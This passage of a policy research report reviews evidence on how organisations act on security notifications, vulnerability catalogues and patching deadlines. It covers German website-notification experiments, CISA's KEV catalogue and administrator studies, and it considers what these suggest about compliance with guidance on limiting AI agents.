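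The comments about the CERT are discouraging for an agency that relies on its reputation. One owner said its address "didn't mean anything to me". Another found it implausible that a federal office would check an unimportant website for free, and concluded that the email had to be spam. In interviews before the experiment, only four of 25 owners of hacked sites had named the federal cyber security office as a suitable sender, while 12 had named the police. These interviews cannot show how common each attitude is, since only a fifth of the owners reached by phone agreed to take part. They do suggest that official status added so little because many owners never saw who had written, and some who did had never heard of the sender.

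### Letters, attack descriptions and mass email

Security agencies often describe how an attack could unfold, presumably to make the risk easier to grasp. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) tested such descriptions on 1,359 operators of German websites that exposed internal files. In most cases the file was a page listing the site's software and its versions, which the operator could simply delete. The researchers sent letters or emails, with or without a description of what an attacker might do, and left 304 operators as a control group.

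Within a month, 59% of those who got letters had fixed all their faults, compared with 40% of those who got emails and 4.3% of the control group. Letters probably did better partly because they avoided spam filters. Among recipients who had clearly read the message, because they replied or opened the linked checking tool, the gap was smaller, at 90.3% for letters and 85.3% for emails. The 500 letters cost about €400 to send and took about five hours to print and stuff into envelopes.

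The descriptions of attacks did not help. In emails they barely changed the fix rate (39.3% without a description, 40.4% with one), and in letters they lowered it from 64.3% to 51.9%, a drop too large to dismiss easily as chance. The drop came from letters about the page that lists software versions, and their wording may explain it. The plain letter said that this information should not be public for security reasons. The longer one added that an attacker could use it to find outdated software and, if the software was outdated, exploit it. An operator who kept everything up to date could conclude that there was no danger. Maass and colleagues consider a similar explanation, but can only guess why the same words did no harm in emails. Perhaps technical staff read the emails and office staff opened the letters.

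The May guidance on AI agents is full of attack scenarios, many of which depend on a mistake by the company, such as granting excessive access. A manager who believes the company has not made that mistake may stop reading. One puzzling result about one kind of file is a good reason to test such scenarios before assuming that they persuade, though it is not enough to show that they backfire.

Finding addresses by hand is slow, so researchers have also tried contacting owners automatically, on a much larger scale. In early 2017, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a campaign covering more than 24,000 website domains, which they describe in *Didn’t You Hear Me?*. They compared six kinds of email, including digitally signed messages, formatted messages with a logo, and a friendly note that only asked for the right contact person. According to Hennig and colleagues, 24% of the notified owners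 secured exposed code repositories, which store a site's source code and its history, and 17% fixed a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The obstacles included spam filters, distrust, and owners who knew about the fault but hesitated to fix it.

Stock and colleagues then tried letters, telephone calls and social media on people who had not responded to email, and found no clearly better channel. Maass and colleagues note that 18 of the 67 letters came back undelivered. Letters beat emails in two other experiments, possibly because they work better as a first contact in Germany, where the law requires postal addresses, than as a last resort for people elsewhere who have ignored everything else.

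The 2021 campaign by Utz and colleagues was larger still, at 159,035 domains. It covered exposed code repositories and four privacy faults, such as a missing privacy policy. After a week, the emails had raised the fix rate for exposed repositories by less than two percentage points compared with the control group. For the privacy faults, the difference ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 points. Only 55.5% of the notified domains had at least one email reach the receiving mail server. The figure was 87.8% when the researchers had found an address on the website and 33.8% when they guessed generic ones, such as "info@" or "webmaster@".

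Poor delivery explains only part of the failure. The researchers' statistical model implies that about 13% of sites with exposed repositories where an email got through had fixed the fault by early December, compared with 10% of controls. When operators in Germany got a message in German at an address someone had looked up by hand, 41% fixed roughly the same fault. That comparison rests on only 71 operators in the smaller experiment, and the samples differ in other ways. But it suggests that a mass email in English from unfamiliar researchers loses most of the effect that a careful message can have.

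### Why the experiments disagree about framing

The two main German experiments appear to contradict each other. In one, the right sender and wording nearly doubled the response to emails, but in the other neither had a measurable effect.

The two experiments' findings about senders are mostly compatible. The gap between the best and worst sender in the Google Analytics experiment was about six points, and the later experiment was too small to detect a gap of that size. With about 110 usable sites for each wording and a fix rate near 42%, even a comparison of two wordings has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The later experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as that of citing the GDPR, which was also about 13 points. It would have been less likely to miss one as large as the 21-point gap between the privacy message and the message about fines.

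Wording also mattered within the email groups of the Google Analytics experiment. Averaged across the three senders, about 38% of owners acted on emails about privacy and 59% on emails about fines, so the use of email does not explain the difference in framing. Distrust does not explain it well either. It kept some owners from acting on any message, but the least trusted sender in the earlier experiment did about as well as a more trusted one.

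A better explanation is that the hack was much harder to fix. Among owners who used the Google Analytics checking tool and fixed the setting, half did so within about two hours of their first check, and the quickest quarter within 3.3 minutes. To remove a hidden redirect, an owner has to find code that an attacker has concealed. More pressure does little to help an owner who cannot find the problem or believes it has gone. But a more alarming message does not always work better even when the fix is easy, as the letters about exposed files showed.

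The threats also differed in content. Hennig and colleagues avoided a legal framing because German law gave only vague grounds for holding the owners of hacked sites liable, and they did not want to cause needless fear. Their nearest equivalent was a warning from the hosting companies that they might suspend the site. The companies could carry out this threat, but owners responded to it slightly less often than to the other two wordings, so the sender's ability to impose a consequence is not enough.

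Utz and colleagues warned some recipients about fines and found that it made no measurable difference. Hennig and colleagues wrongly cite their study as evidence that such warnings work. But the study is weaker evidence against legal framing than it appears, because all of its privacy emails explained why the fault broke the law, including those that did not mention fines. The experiment therefore tested whether mentioning a fine adds anything once the recipient knows about the legal breach. In the Google Analytics experiment, mentioning a fine in addition to the breach added only about eight points overall, and almost nothing in emails from the private citizen.

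Together, the results suggest that telling an owner about a real legal duty can help considerably if the owner reads the message and can easily comply. They give much less reason to think that other threats help, or that mentioning a fine always adds much.

### From a private message to public advice about AI

These experiments would apply most directly to AI faults that someone can detect from outside the organisation. For example, a scan might find that anyone on the internet can open the control page of a company's AI agent. A national agency could write to the company, name the page and explain how to close it, much as CISA's ransomware pilot does for other systems. There is little reason to expect owners to respond very differently because the exposed system uses AI.

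It is harder to write an effective advisory on AI agents, because readers must be persuaded that it applies to them. Even personal messages often don't persuade them. Utz and colleagues surveyed people they had told about a privacy fault, and 20.3% of the respondents thought that the GDPR did not apply to their site. Some were in Britain and believed that the rules no longer applied to them after it left the EU, although British law contains nearly the same rules. Others wrongly believed that they did not process any personal data. The term "low-risk" is vaguer than either of these legal questions, so a manager who wants to keep an AI agent can even more easily decide that the advice is meant for someone else.

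Following advice to keep agents away from valuable work also means giving up something useful. A small trial hints at what happens when people want to keep a tool. For *Is Personalization Worth It?*, Kriecherbauer, Schwank and colleagues (2024) emailed 79 German fitness and sports bloggers whose sites ran Google Analytics before visitors had consented. Posing as an unhappy reader, they asked the bloggers to change this. Half of the emails used the blogger's first name and summarised the latest post, but this made no apparent difference. Seven of the 40 bloggers who got a personal email complied, as did eight of the 39 who got a generic one. In the control group, four of 39 made the change without any email.

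Waiting for consent means losing data on every visitor who refuses, so complying meant giving up more for these bloggers than shortening visitors' addresses had for the owners in 2019. Two of the bloggers replied that they needed Google Analytics, and a survey respondent called its features essential for making money. Of the notified bloggers, 19% complied, about half the rate that followed a private citizen's emails about privacy in the earlier experiment. The trial is too small, and differs from the earlier one in too many other ways, to prove that the tool's benefits explain the lower rate. Still, the result fits the earlier example of a company that applies a patch after an advisory but keeps its profitable agent.

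The bloggers' replies also show why researchers should be wary of what companies say about their AI agents. Six bloggers said they had removed Google Analytics or would do so, but only four of them had. Another five said that Google Analytics started only after visitors consented. Kriecherbauer and colleagues told them this was wrong and sent a link to a checking tool, but none of the five fixed the problem. The researchers could catch these false claims by rescanning the blogs. An outside scan can't show whether a company has kept its agents to low-risk tasks, so a survey would probably count some good intentions and honest mistakes as compliance.

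Partial compliance is another likely outcome. In 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb wrote to more than 500 companies about consent notices that regulators considered unlawful. According to Utz and colleagues, the companies fixed 42% of the individual violations within 30 days, but 82% of the companies still had some problem. The campaign was meant to prepare formal complaints, so its results don't cleanly isolate the effect of the letters. Companies might well respond similarly to the May guidance, which contains more than 100 practices, by adopting convenient ones such as logging while leaving the agent's role unchanged.

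Unlike a private message, a public advisory can attract press coverage and reach suppliers, customers and boards at the same time. If mass emails that name a fault on the recipient's own site raise fix rates by only a few percentage points, an advisory that names nobody would probably do less if it relied only on organisations reading it. Wider attention could make up for this. Hennig and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on website security certificates that browsers were about to stop trusting. About 90% of sites had dealt with the problem after 40 days, whether or not the researchers had written to them. The issue was well known, and owners who did nothing risked having browsers block visitors from their sites. A company that ignores the advice on AI agents faces no such automatic penalty, so publicity would have to work without one.

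## What patching records show about official lists and deadlines

Since 2021, the US government has ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in its KEV catalogue, a list of flaws under attack, by set deadlines. Everyone else can read the same list but doesn't have to act on it, so comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment on what an order adds to public advice. Security companies have recorded how quickly both groups patch, across far more organisations than any notification experiment has reached. But nobody assigned the flaws or the deadlines at random, so other differences could explain much of the pattern in these records.

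### The catalogue and the orders behind it

CISA launched the catalogue in November 2021, together with the directive BOD 22-01. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier (the standard reference number for a publicly known flaw), reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer. In February 2026 the catalogue held 1,517 flaws, about 0.5% of all those ever published.

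Under the 2021 directive, agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could change these deadlines, and from early 2022 it mostly gave agencies three weeks. The directive did not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

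CISA (2026) replaced this system in June. For each flaw, agencies now consider whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control a successful attacker would gain. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that, depending on the answers, agencies have between 3 and 60 days to fix the flaw or can wait until the system's next major upgrade. For the most urgent flaws, they must also check whether somebody has already broken in. The patching data discussed below all predate this change.

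The new directive may indirectly affect some private companies, because it requires agencies to review their contracts with suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, is requiring providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Cloud companies that serve the government may therefore patch faster, which would also protect their private customers.

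### Why organisations fix listed flaws faster

Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, scans the internet for vulnerable systems. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used its scans of 1.4 million organisations in 2023. Bitsight could detect 7,772 flaws, including 195 in the catalogue, or about a fifth of the flaws it listed at the time. The scans cover only systems that face the internet, so they miss nearly all the software on people's laptops.

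Edwards measured repair speed with survival curves, a method from medical statistics that includes cases where the flaw has not yet been fixed. A simple average of repair times would leave those cases out and make organisations look faster than they are. Suppose scans find a flaw at 100 organisations and 30 of them fix it in the first month, leaving 70% vulnerable. Of the remaining 70, 20 have no data for a second month because the flaw was found there only recently. Of the other 50, 10 fix the flaw in the second month and 40 (80%) do not. The curve is then at 56% (80% of 70%). The median repair time is the point at which the curve falls to 50%.

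The median time to patch was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the rest. This difference alone doesn't show that listing a flaw makes organisations patch it three and a half times as fast.

Severity explains part of the gap. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, the top rating on the standard severity scale, compared with 30% of unlisted flaws. If organisations ignored the catalogue and fixed 60% of critical flaws and 30% of all others within six months, they would still fix 48% of listed flaws and 39% of unlisted ones.

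Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted critical ones, and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast as unlisted ones. Among medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. If the catalogue itself made organisations patch faster, one might expect the gap to be larger for less severe flaws, because a critical flaw is already near the top of a company's queue, while a medium one might otherwise wait for months. CISA created the catalogue partly because attackers also use flaws with modest scores. However, the medium-severity result is based on few listed flaws, since only about 80 of the 195 were below critical and those include the high-severity ones.

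Listed flaws also differ from others of the same severity, because attackers are using them and a fix exists. In Edwards's data, organisations fixed the listed flaws that CISA marks as used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. But CISA made these marks public only in October 2023, so for most of the year that Edwards studied, companies cannot have been responding to them. They were probably responding to the attacks, to news of them, or to something else that these flaws have in common. The gap between listed and unlisted critical flaws is similar in size, and it too could have arisen mostly without an official label.

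Edwards's curves start on the day Bitsight first detected a flaw at an organisation, which could be well before CISA listed it. An organisation that patched before the listing could therefore still make the catalogue look effective.

An earlier Bitsight study has a similar problem with CISA's alerts. In *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month*, Al Rashid tracked 140 flaws at 101,201 enterprises. For a typical flaw, about 5% of the enterprises that still had it fixed it each month. Of the 38 flaws that CISA's alerts covered, 21 (55%) disappeared much faster than that, compared with 12 of the other 102 (12%). Flaws that people discussed on Twitter were also more likely to disappear quickly (38% compared with 14%). Al Rashid suggests that the discussion itself helped, but the most serious flaws probably attracted the most tweets. The 140 flaws also included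 medium-severity ones, which could not count as fast under the study's definition. If CISA seldom issued alerts about those, the comparison exaggerates the difference between flaws with and without alerts.

### The weeks after a listing

Qualys sells software that finds and fixes security flaws, so it has data from inside its customers' networks. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record follows one listed flaw on one device. The main survival curves start on the day CISA listed the flaw, so they are more useful than Bitsight's for this question. The years in the table run from November to October.

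| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the listing | 22.5% | 6.3% | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Still open after 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Still open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Still open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Still open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

In the latest year, companies had fixed 12% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, so the listing cannot have caused those repairs. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), a shorter account of the same data, credits them to organisations that assess risk themselves and don't wait for CISA.

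Qualys also gives the number of cases open at each date, so we can calculate how fast companies closed them. In 2024–25, companies closed about 21% of the cases open on the day of the listing within a week, then about 20% of the remainder in each of the next three weeks. After that, the pace fell to about 6% a week. Companies therefore closed cases at nearly the same rate in the first week as in the next three. The listing may still have raised the pace for the whole month, but testing this would require data on how fast companies were patching the same flaws in the weeks before the listing.

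Even that might not be enough, because the patch can come out at about the same time as the listing. CISA says that attackers start using 42% of the flaws they exploit on the day of disclosure and 50% within two days, and that it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of learning that a flaw has been exploited. For many flaws, the weeks after the listing may therefore also be the first weeks when companies could install a patch.

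The table also shows that a simple comparison of two periods could easily mislead. The share of cases still open after 28 days rose from 27% in 2023–24 to 35% in 2024–25. If CISA had rewritten its catalogue entries in November 2024, the new wording would have seemed to slow patching.

Qualys blames the rise on volume. Cases grew by 78% in a year, while the median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days for cases that companies eventually fixed. Qualys, which sells automation, concludes that patching by hand has reached its limit and that companies need to automate. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* gives some reason for doubt. It estimates that a typical organisation has ten times the capacity it needs to keep up with new catalogue entries. That estimate may not hold for the volumes of 2025, but if it is even roughly right, many companies could clear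 their listed flaws by fixing them first, and the backlog partly reflects their priorities.

Qualys's customers appear to patch much faster than the organisations in Bitsight's study, where half of the listed flaws were still unfixed after almost six months. Qualys's customers pay for a tool that finds flaws, and their records include laptops and desktop computers, which companies can often patch automatically. Bitsight also tracked whole organisations, so one unpatched server could keep a company classed as vulnerable.

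Repair times vary greatly with the kind of system. Qualys examined 52 listed flaws and found that the median repair time for those on laptops and similar devices was consistently under 14 days. For a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment, it was 232 days. CISA had listed all of these flaws, but patching network equipment usually requires planned downtime and manual work. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, a study of server software at more than 150,000 American organisations between 2000 and 2018, also links organisations' responses to the burden of updating, which depends partly on whether the software runs on a cloud platform. It found that 57% of organisations used software with severe flaws even though secure versions were available.

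For AI, this variation may be the most useful finding in the patching records. Organisations can apparently take nearly eight months instead of two weeks to respond when a fix is disruptive, even if the flaw is on an official list of active threats. This suggests they may not promptly follow advice to take an AI agent off valuable work.

### What a binding deadline adds

The catalogue's deadlines bind only federal agencies, so Edwards could compare agencies with other organisations. Agencies met the deadlines 63% more often, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, they were on time in 53.6% of cases, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

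If the order explains that whole gap, agencies would have fixed about 34 out of 100 critical flaws with a one-week deadline on time without the order, and they fixed another 19 on time because of it. They were late with the remaining 46 or so.

The order probably does not explain the whole gap, because agencies also got more help. CISA gave them dashboards that mark listed flaws on their own systems, and it was working on alerts within 24 hours of finding a new one. Private companies can buy similar tools or sign up for CISA's free scans, but many have done neither. The figures therefore reflect both the order and help similar to the personal notifications in the German experiments.

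Size may matter too, since many federal agencies are large. Edwards found that larger organisations fixed listed flaws faster, which would favour the agencies. But Al Rashid found that enterprises with at least 1,000 staff took 8% to 45% longer than smaller ones, so it isn't clear which way size biases the comparison.

An older directive, BOD 19-02, already required agencies to fix critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems, which are the ones Bitsight scans. An agency that patched a critical flaw on time may have been obeying either directive or both. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the catalogue's deadlines, though it is still relevant to the effect of orders in general.

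One of Edwards's findings is some evidence that the directive has an effect. Governments as a whole, including state and local bodies that the directive does not bind, were among the slower groups to fix listed flaws, so public bodies in general do not seem to patch quickly. However, federal agencies may have bigger budgets and more specialists than a town council.

The comparison also cannot measure the catalogue's effect as advice, because organisations outside the federal government could read it too. Some treat it almost as an obligation. Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, writes in *KEVology* that people often use it as a simple list of things to fix for compliance, which was never its purpose. If the list makes private companies patch faster, the gap between them and the agencies understates the combined effect of publishing it and making it binding.

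It would help to know how agencies handled flaws that neither directive covered, such as medium-severity flaws outside the catalogue. If agencies were also 15 points more likely than other organisations to fix those within three weeks, the deadlines would explain little of the difference. The case for an effect would be much stronger if there were no such gap. It seems likely that the orders and the help that came with them sped agencies up, but we can't tell how much was due to compulsion alone.

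Even taken at face value, a 15-point effect is modest for an order that in most cases required only installing an available patch. If a government told its departments to restrict their AI agents by a certain date, without inspections or penalties, many would probably miss the deadline.

### The ransomware warning pilot

CISA's ransomware pilot warns device owners individually, but private owners are under no order to act. The Record reported that CISA sent 1,754 notifications in 2023, including 641 to government bodies, a group that includes schools and universities, and 440 to healthcare organisations. In 852 cases, or 49%, the owner then patched the device, put another protection in place or took it offline.

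There was no control group, so whether 49% is impressive depends on how long CISA waited before counting, which The Record doesn't report. At the typical rate of 5% a month that Al Rashid found, owners would fix 14% of flaws within three months and 46% within a year without any warning. In Edwards's study, half of the listed flaws were gone within six months. CISA's warnings probably achieved a lot if it counted after a few weeks, but they might have achieved very little if it waited six months or more.

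The German experiments make a substantial effect plausible. But deleting an exposed file is easier than patching a hospital's server, and owners who haven't fixed a well-known flaw months after its disclosure may be unusually slow or face unusual difficulties.

CISA also says that organisations in its free scanning service typically cut their exposure by 40% within a year. Organisations that volunteer for scans presumably already want to improve. Even without the service, fixing 5% of the remaining flaws each month would clear 46% of an existing set in a year, although new ones would keep appearing.

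### Studies that could separate the causes

None of these studies compares the change in the pace of repairs from just before to just after a CISA listing with the change for similar flaws that CISA didn't list. If companies fix 5% of the remaining cases of a flaw each week before CISA lists it and 20% each week afterwards, the listing appears to raise the weekly rate by 15 percentage points. But if the rate for a similar unlisted flaw, which attackers began to exploit at the same time, rises from 5% to 15%, then ten of those points would have come from the attacks and publicity, and only five from the listing.

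Researchers could choose the comparison group from many exploited flaws, as the Cyentia Institute found that about 94% of the flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation are not in CISA's catalogue. They would have to choose carefully, because CISA may leave out flaws in products that few organisations use or that federal agencies don't need, and companies might treat those flaws differently whether or not CISA listed them.

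Researchers would also need to know when attackers began to exploit each flaw, which public records document poorly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* that most recorded exploitation dates are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw. In 1,041 cases, the catalogue was listing or importing a backlog that day. One data collector had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack, and this accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. A researcher using such dates could easily mistake the effect of an attack for the effect of a listing.

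But backlogs could also help test whether listing a flaw leads organisations to repair it. When CISA started the catalogue, it added many old flaws in large batches, and those with six-month deadlines were typically about two and a half years old. For most of them, the listing was probably the only new event that week. A sudden rise in repairs would therefore be fairly good evidence that the listing caused it, especially if similar old flaws outside the catalogue showed no rise. Qualys's survival data start in the month of the launch, so this test would need older records.

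The new directive offers another way to test whether deadlines affect patching. According to the security company Tenable, a listed flaw's deadline now depends on factors such as whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Since June 2026, agencies have had shorter deadlines for some flaws but can postpone patching lower-risk ones. Most private companies had no such change. If agencies slowed down on the flaws they may now postpone, and private companies did not, the old deadlines must have had some effect.

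CISA could run the pilot as a randomised experiment with little extra effort. If staff cannot contact every owner on the same day, they could choose at random whom to contact first, then check how many owners in each group were still exposed just before contacting the second group. With 877 owners in each group, or 1,754 in total as in 2023, the difference between the two shares would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Owners in the second group would remain exposed for longer, so CISA would have to keep the delay short and might have to leave out the most dangerous flaws.

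### Whether a list could cover AI agents

Some problems with AI would fit the existing catalogue. If attackers exploit a numbered flaw in the software that runs an agent, and the software's maker releases a patch, CISA can list the flaw. Companies would probably patch it much as they do other listed flaws, quickly where the update is automatic and slowly where it interrupts something important.

The May guidance's limit on agents' tasks is harder to turn into a list, because someone has to judge what counts as low-risk. This would matter even if every manager agreed with the advice, because many companies receive the catalogue through software. CISA names several commercial scanners that automatically flag listed flaws, so a technician may see a warning beside a server without having read the catalogue. For software to help in a similar way with AI, agencies would have to translate their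 advice into conditions it can check, such as whether an agent's account can make payments without a second person's approval.

The catalogue also offers little to organisations that cannot patch, such as a factory that cannot stop its machines. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, reviewed 1,391 entries and found that only about 13% came with specific alternatives to patching. Advice on AI agents consists largely of measures other than patches, so patching records are weak evidence of how well companies would follow it.

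The closest parallel to giving up an AI agent is taking a device offline. The 2021 directive required this of agencies that could not patch in time, and owners in the ransomware pilot could also respond this way. But the total of 852 does not separate owners who switched a device off from those who installed a patch, and an outside scan may not distinguish a repaired server from one taken offline. Knowing how many owners switched a device off, and how much they had relied on it, would be more useful for predicting the response to advice on agents.

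## How organisations read and handle advisories

Patching records show how long organisations take to fix a flaw, but not why. To find out, researchers have interviewed and surveyed the people who deal with updates and warnings. Specialist staff mostly hear about software flaws. They then have to work out whether a warning applies to them, whether the remedy is safe and who can approve it. Some warnings reach people who have no power to act on them.

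### Why administrators wait

*Keepers of the Machines* (Li, Malkin and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 102 US system administrators, who run organisations' computers, and interviewed 17. *To Patch, or not To Patch? That is the Question* (Jenkins, Wolters and Vaniea, 2022) reports that 78% of those surveyed learned about updates from security advisories, 71% from the software's maker, 53% from professional mailing lists and 52% from online forums. The advisories include those that software makers publish, so fewer than 78% may read official ones. Still, these specialists are much better informed than British businesses in general, very few of which name the NCSC as a source without prompting.

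Organisations don't always install updates quickly once they know about them. In 2018, Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues interviewed seven administrators at companies with offices in Germany, then surveyed 67 administrators, most of them in Europe (*Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, 2020). All but one of the 67 agreed that timely security updates are important, but only 30 said they had updates on all their systems within a week, and nine said it took more than a month.

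They worried most that the update itself would cause problems. At least occasionally, 91% of them had delayed an update over concerns about stability, and 88% over concerns about downtime. One interviewee said "you look like an idiot, when you kill a git server" (a machine that stores programmers' code). Colleagues notice a broken server within minutes, while a late patch usually has no visible consequence. An administrator may therefore have a personal reason to wait even when the company would be better off patching.

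Another interviewee used to update his servers only three times a year because each update took them out of service for a long time. After moving to a newer version of the operating system that needed almost no downtime, he began updating once a week, about 17 times as often. This is only one person's account, but few warnings could increase the frequency of updates that much.

Nurse's review of the research adds other reasons for not patching, including staff shortages, unreliable tools and a belief that attackers won't use the flaw. It also lists faulty patches, which help explain why administrators rely so much on one another. An advisory can describe how dangerous a flaw is, but not whether the patch will break a particular company's payroll system. An administrator who has already installed the patch on a similar system may know that.

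Jenkins and colleagues studied two Microsoft updates from August 2017 using 42 web pages, including forum threads with 489 posts and comments. Both updates fixed critical flaws, and neither had known problems when it came out. Administrators then reported faults, compared their systems and shared workarounds, and respected members of these communities summarised the findings for everyone else. Microsoft issued a correction that created new security problems, then issued a second one.

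These updates show why a careful administrator might wait, but not how often waiting helps, because the researchers chose them for how much went wrong. The risk that a patch causes unexpected trouble is highest on the day of its release and falls as other people try it, while the risk of an attack grows. In an older model that Jenkins and colleagues cite, the best times to patch were 10 and 30 days after release. If attackers can now develop an exploit within hours, as the Australian Signals Directorate warned in 2026, a ten-day wait is much more dangerous than it was when researchers built that model.

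Managers advised to restrict an AI agent will likewise want to know what stops working when the agent loses access to the customer database. They can't learn that about their own company from the May guidance. Another company that has tried the restriction might be able to tell them, so they may turn to their peers for advice about agents too.

### Matching an advisory to the organisation's systems

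Wunder and colleagues interviewed three security specialists and then surveyed 197 people who regularly work with advisories, between September 2023 and February 2024. On average, respondents subscribed to 12 mailing lists or similar services. Many often received advisories about products they didn't have, but most did not think they were missing important ones.

Only 24% of respondents found it easy to match the products in an advisory to their own systems, while 43% found it complicated. One interviewee explained that an advisory may name a specific model of industrial controller when the customer's records list only the product family. A person can usually tell that both refer to the same product, but software may not. About 60% of respondents used a system to track their organisation's equipment and software, and automatic matching is hardly possible without one.

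People at companies with roughly 50 to 250 employees found it easiest to match advisories to their systems. Wunder and colleagues suggest that these companies have simpler systems than large ones and more staff for the job than the smallest. A standard, machine-readable format for advisories would save some of this work, but 42% of respondents did not want to automate it. Some complained that advisories contain errors, or feared that installing updates automatically would break a working system.

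When deciding what to do about a flaw, respondents gave the most weight to how likely attackers were to exploit it and how much damage they could do. Company policy and available resources mattered somewhat less. The respondents were unusually expert, with 87% rating their security knowledge as advanced or expert. The researchers recruited partly through security mailing lists, and people who ignore advisories were unlikely to see the invitation, so organisations in general probably handle advisories less well.

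### Systems that nobody thinks they own

Research on Dutch municipalities is especially useful because it checks what staff say against scans of their systems. One study in the doctoral thesis *Patchwork security* (Ethembabaoglu, 2026) used data from internet scanning services to look for known flaws at 322 municipalities in November 2022. The researchers then interviewed 29 IT and security staff at 16 organisations, which together serve 54 municipalities.

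Those 16 organisations had 33 vulnerable systems. Eighteen were at internet addresses that the municipalities had registered with their CSIRT, the team that passes on warnings to local government, but the staff interviewed did not consider these systems their responsibility. Another six were on the staff's own lists but not the CSIRT's, so the CSIRT could not have warned anyone about them. The remaining nine were on both lists, and were the only ones for which a notification could have reached someone who accepted responsibility.

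Staff suspected that many of the disputed systems were online services that other departments had bought, a form of shadow IT (technology that people use without the IT department's knowledge or support). In most cases, staff could not confirm this because they didn't know what the systems were.

Staff did accept responsibility for 15 of the vulnerable systems. They had not known that nine of these were vulnerable or, in some cases, still running. They could not patch three and were retiring the other three. They had not shut down any of the 15 for security reasons, and only a few interviewees said they had the power to do so. For most, the only time they had switched systems off was after the widely reported discovery of the Log4j flaw. One said people start taking a flaw seriously "once a vulnerability hits the news".

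If municipalities shut systems down only during one of the most publicised security emergencies in years, a routine advisory is unlikely to make many organisations stop using an AI agent for valuable work.

One type of official message did seem to produce quick action. Dutch government security rules require municipalities to deal with a flaw within a week when the national CSIRT rates both the likelihood and the potential damage of an attack as high. All the interviewees said they acted on such messages almost immediately. Ethembabaoglu could check this for one product, and found that all seven affected systems were patched within two weeks of the advisory. There was no comparison group, and the rule may explain the speed as much as the message does. The arrangement is still useful because these advisories, unlike the May guidance on AI agents, trigger a duty that everyone already knows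 about.

Other claims by staff matched the evidence less well. Interviewees said that they gave priority to internet-facing systems and serious flaws, yet seven of the 15 systems they accepted as theirs had critical flaws. They were not necessarily dishonest, since they had mostly been unaware of the problem. This is a serious limit on interviews and surveys of any kind, because people can describe only how they treat the warnings and systems they know about, and the greatest danger may be in a system they have forgotten.

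The thesis also includes a study of attribution, the practice of naming who is behind an attack. It compared 13.5 million technical traces of attacks, collected over 14 years, from seven commercial security firms. Only about 1% of the traces appeared in more than one firm's data. When firms had recorded the same trace, they often disagreed about which group was responsible but mostly agreed on the country. These findings bear on whether organisations should believe a warning that blames a particular group. The study didn't measure responses to warnings, so it doesn't show whether municipalities patch faster when a warning names a state-backed attacker.

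### Warnings that never arrive

Ethembabaoglu, Kadenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Them They Are a Responsible Entity, Not a Customer*, studied the municipalities' CSIRT. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they interviewed 26 people, including ten municipal employees and staff from the national cyber security authority and other sectors' CSIRTs. They then discussed the findings with seven CSIRT practitioners in a workshop.

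Some municipal staff considered general advisories essential, but several from larger municipalities said they got the same information sooner elsewhere. The CSIRT for Dutch universities had stopped sending advisories for much the same reason. The CSIRTs for healthcare and the regional water authorities had instead begun to write their own advisories about software common in their sectors.

An advisory may change what an organisation does even when the security team already knows about the flaw. Three municipal interviewees said that their organisations turn advisories directly into tasks in an IT ticketing system, so that each task is assigned to someone and appears in reports. Another used advisories to win arguments with colleagues, because "sometimes they don't take our word for it".

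Official status added little in the German experiment with hacked websites, but some of the website owners had never heard of the federal CERT. A municipal security officer who shows an advisory to a manager can explain who wrote it, so official status may help more inside an organisation than in an email to a stranger.

Ethembabaoglu and colleagues also compared scan results from 2018 to 2024 with the municipal CSIRT's records of the notifications it received. The scans found problems at municipal addresses in 67 types of report, but the national authority passed on only six types. Even for those six, the scans found at least one problem on 1,365 days, while the CSIRT received notifications on only 378 days and received none in 2019.

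The national authority had left out some reports to avoid overwhelming recipients, but a member of the municipal CSIRT who worked on notifications did not know this. The authority's staff could only guess why other reports were missing, suggesting causes such as failed emails or a wrong setting. Municipalities added to the problem by not keeping their details up to date. More than 100 of about 350 had last updated their internet addresses in 2014.

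The failure went undetected for years because nobody checked whether notifications arrived, and some municipalities assumed that receiving none meant they had no problems. Anyone judging the service by counting unpatched systems might have concluded that municipalities were ignoring warnings that, in many cases, had never reached them.

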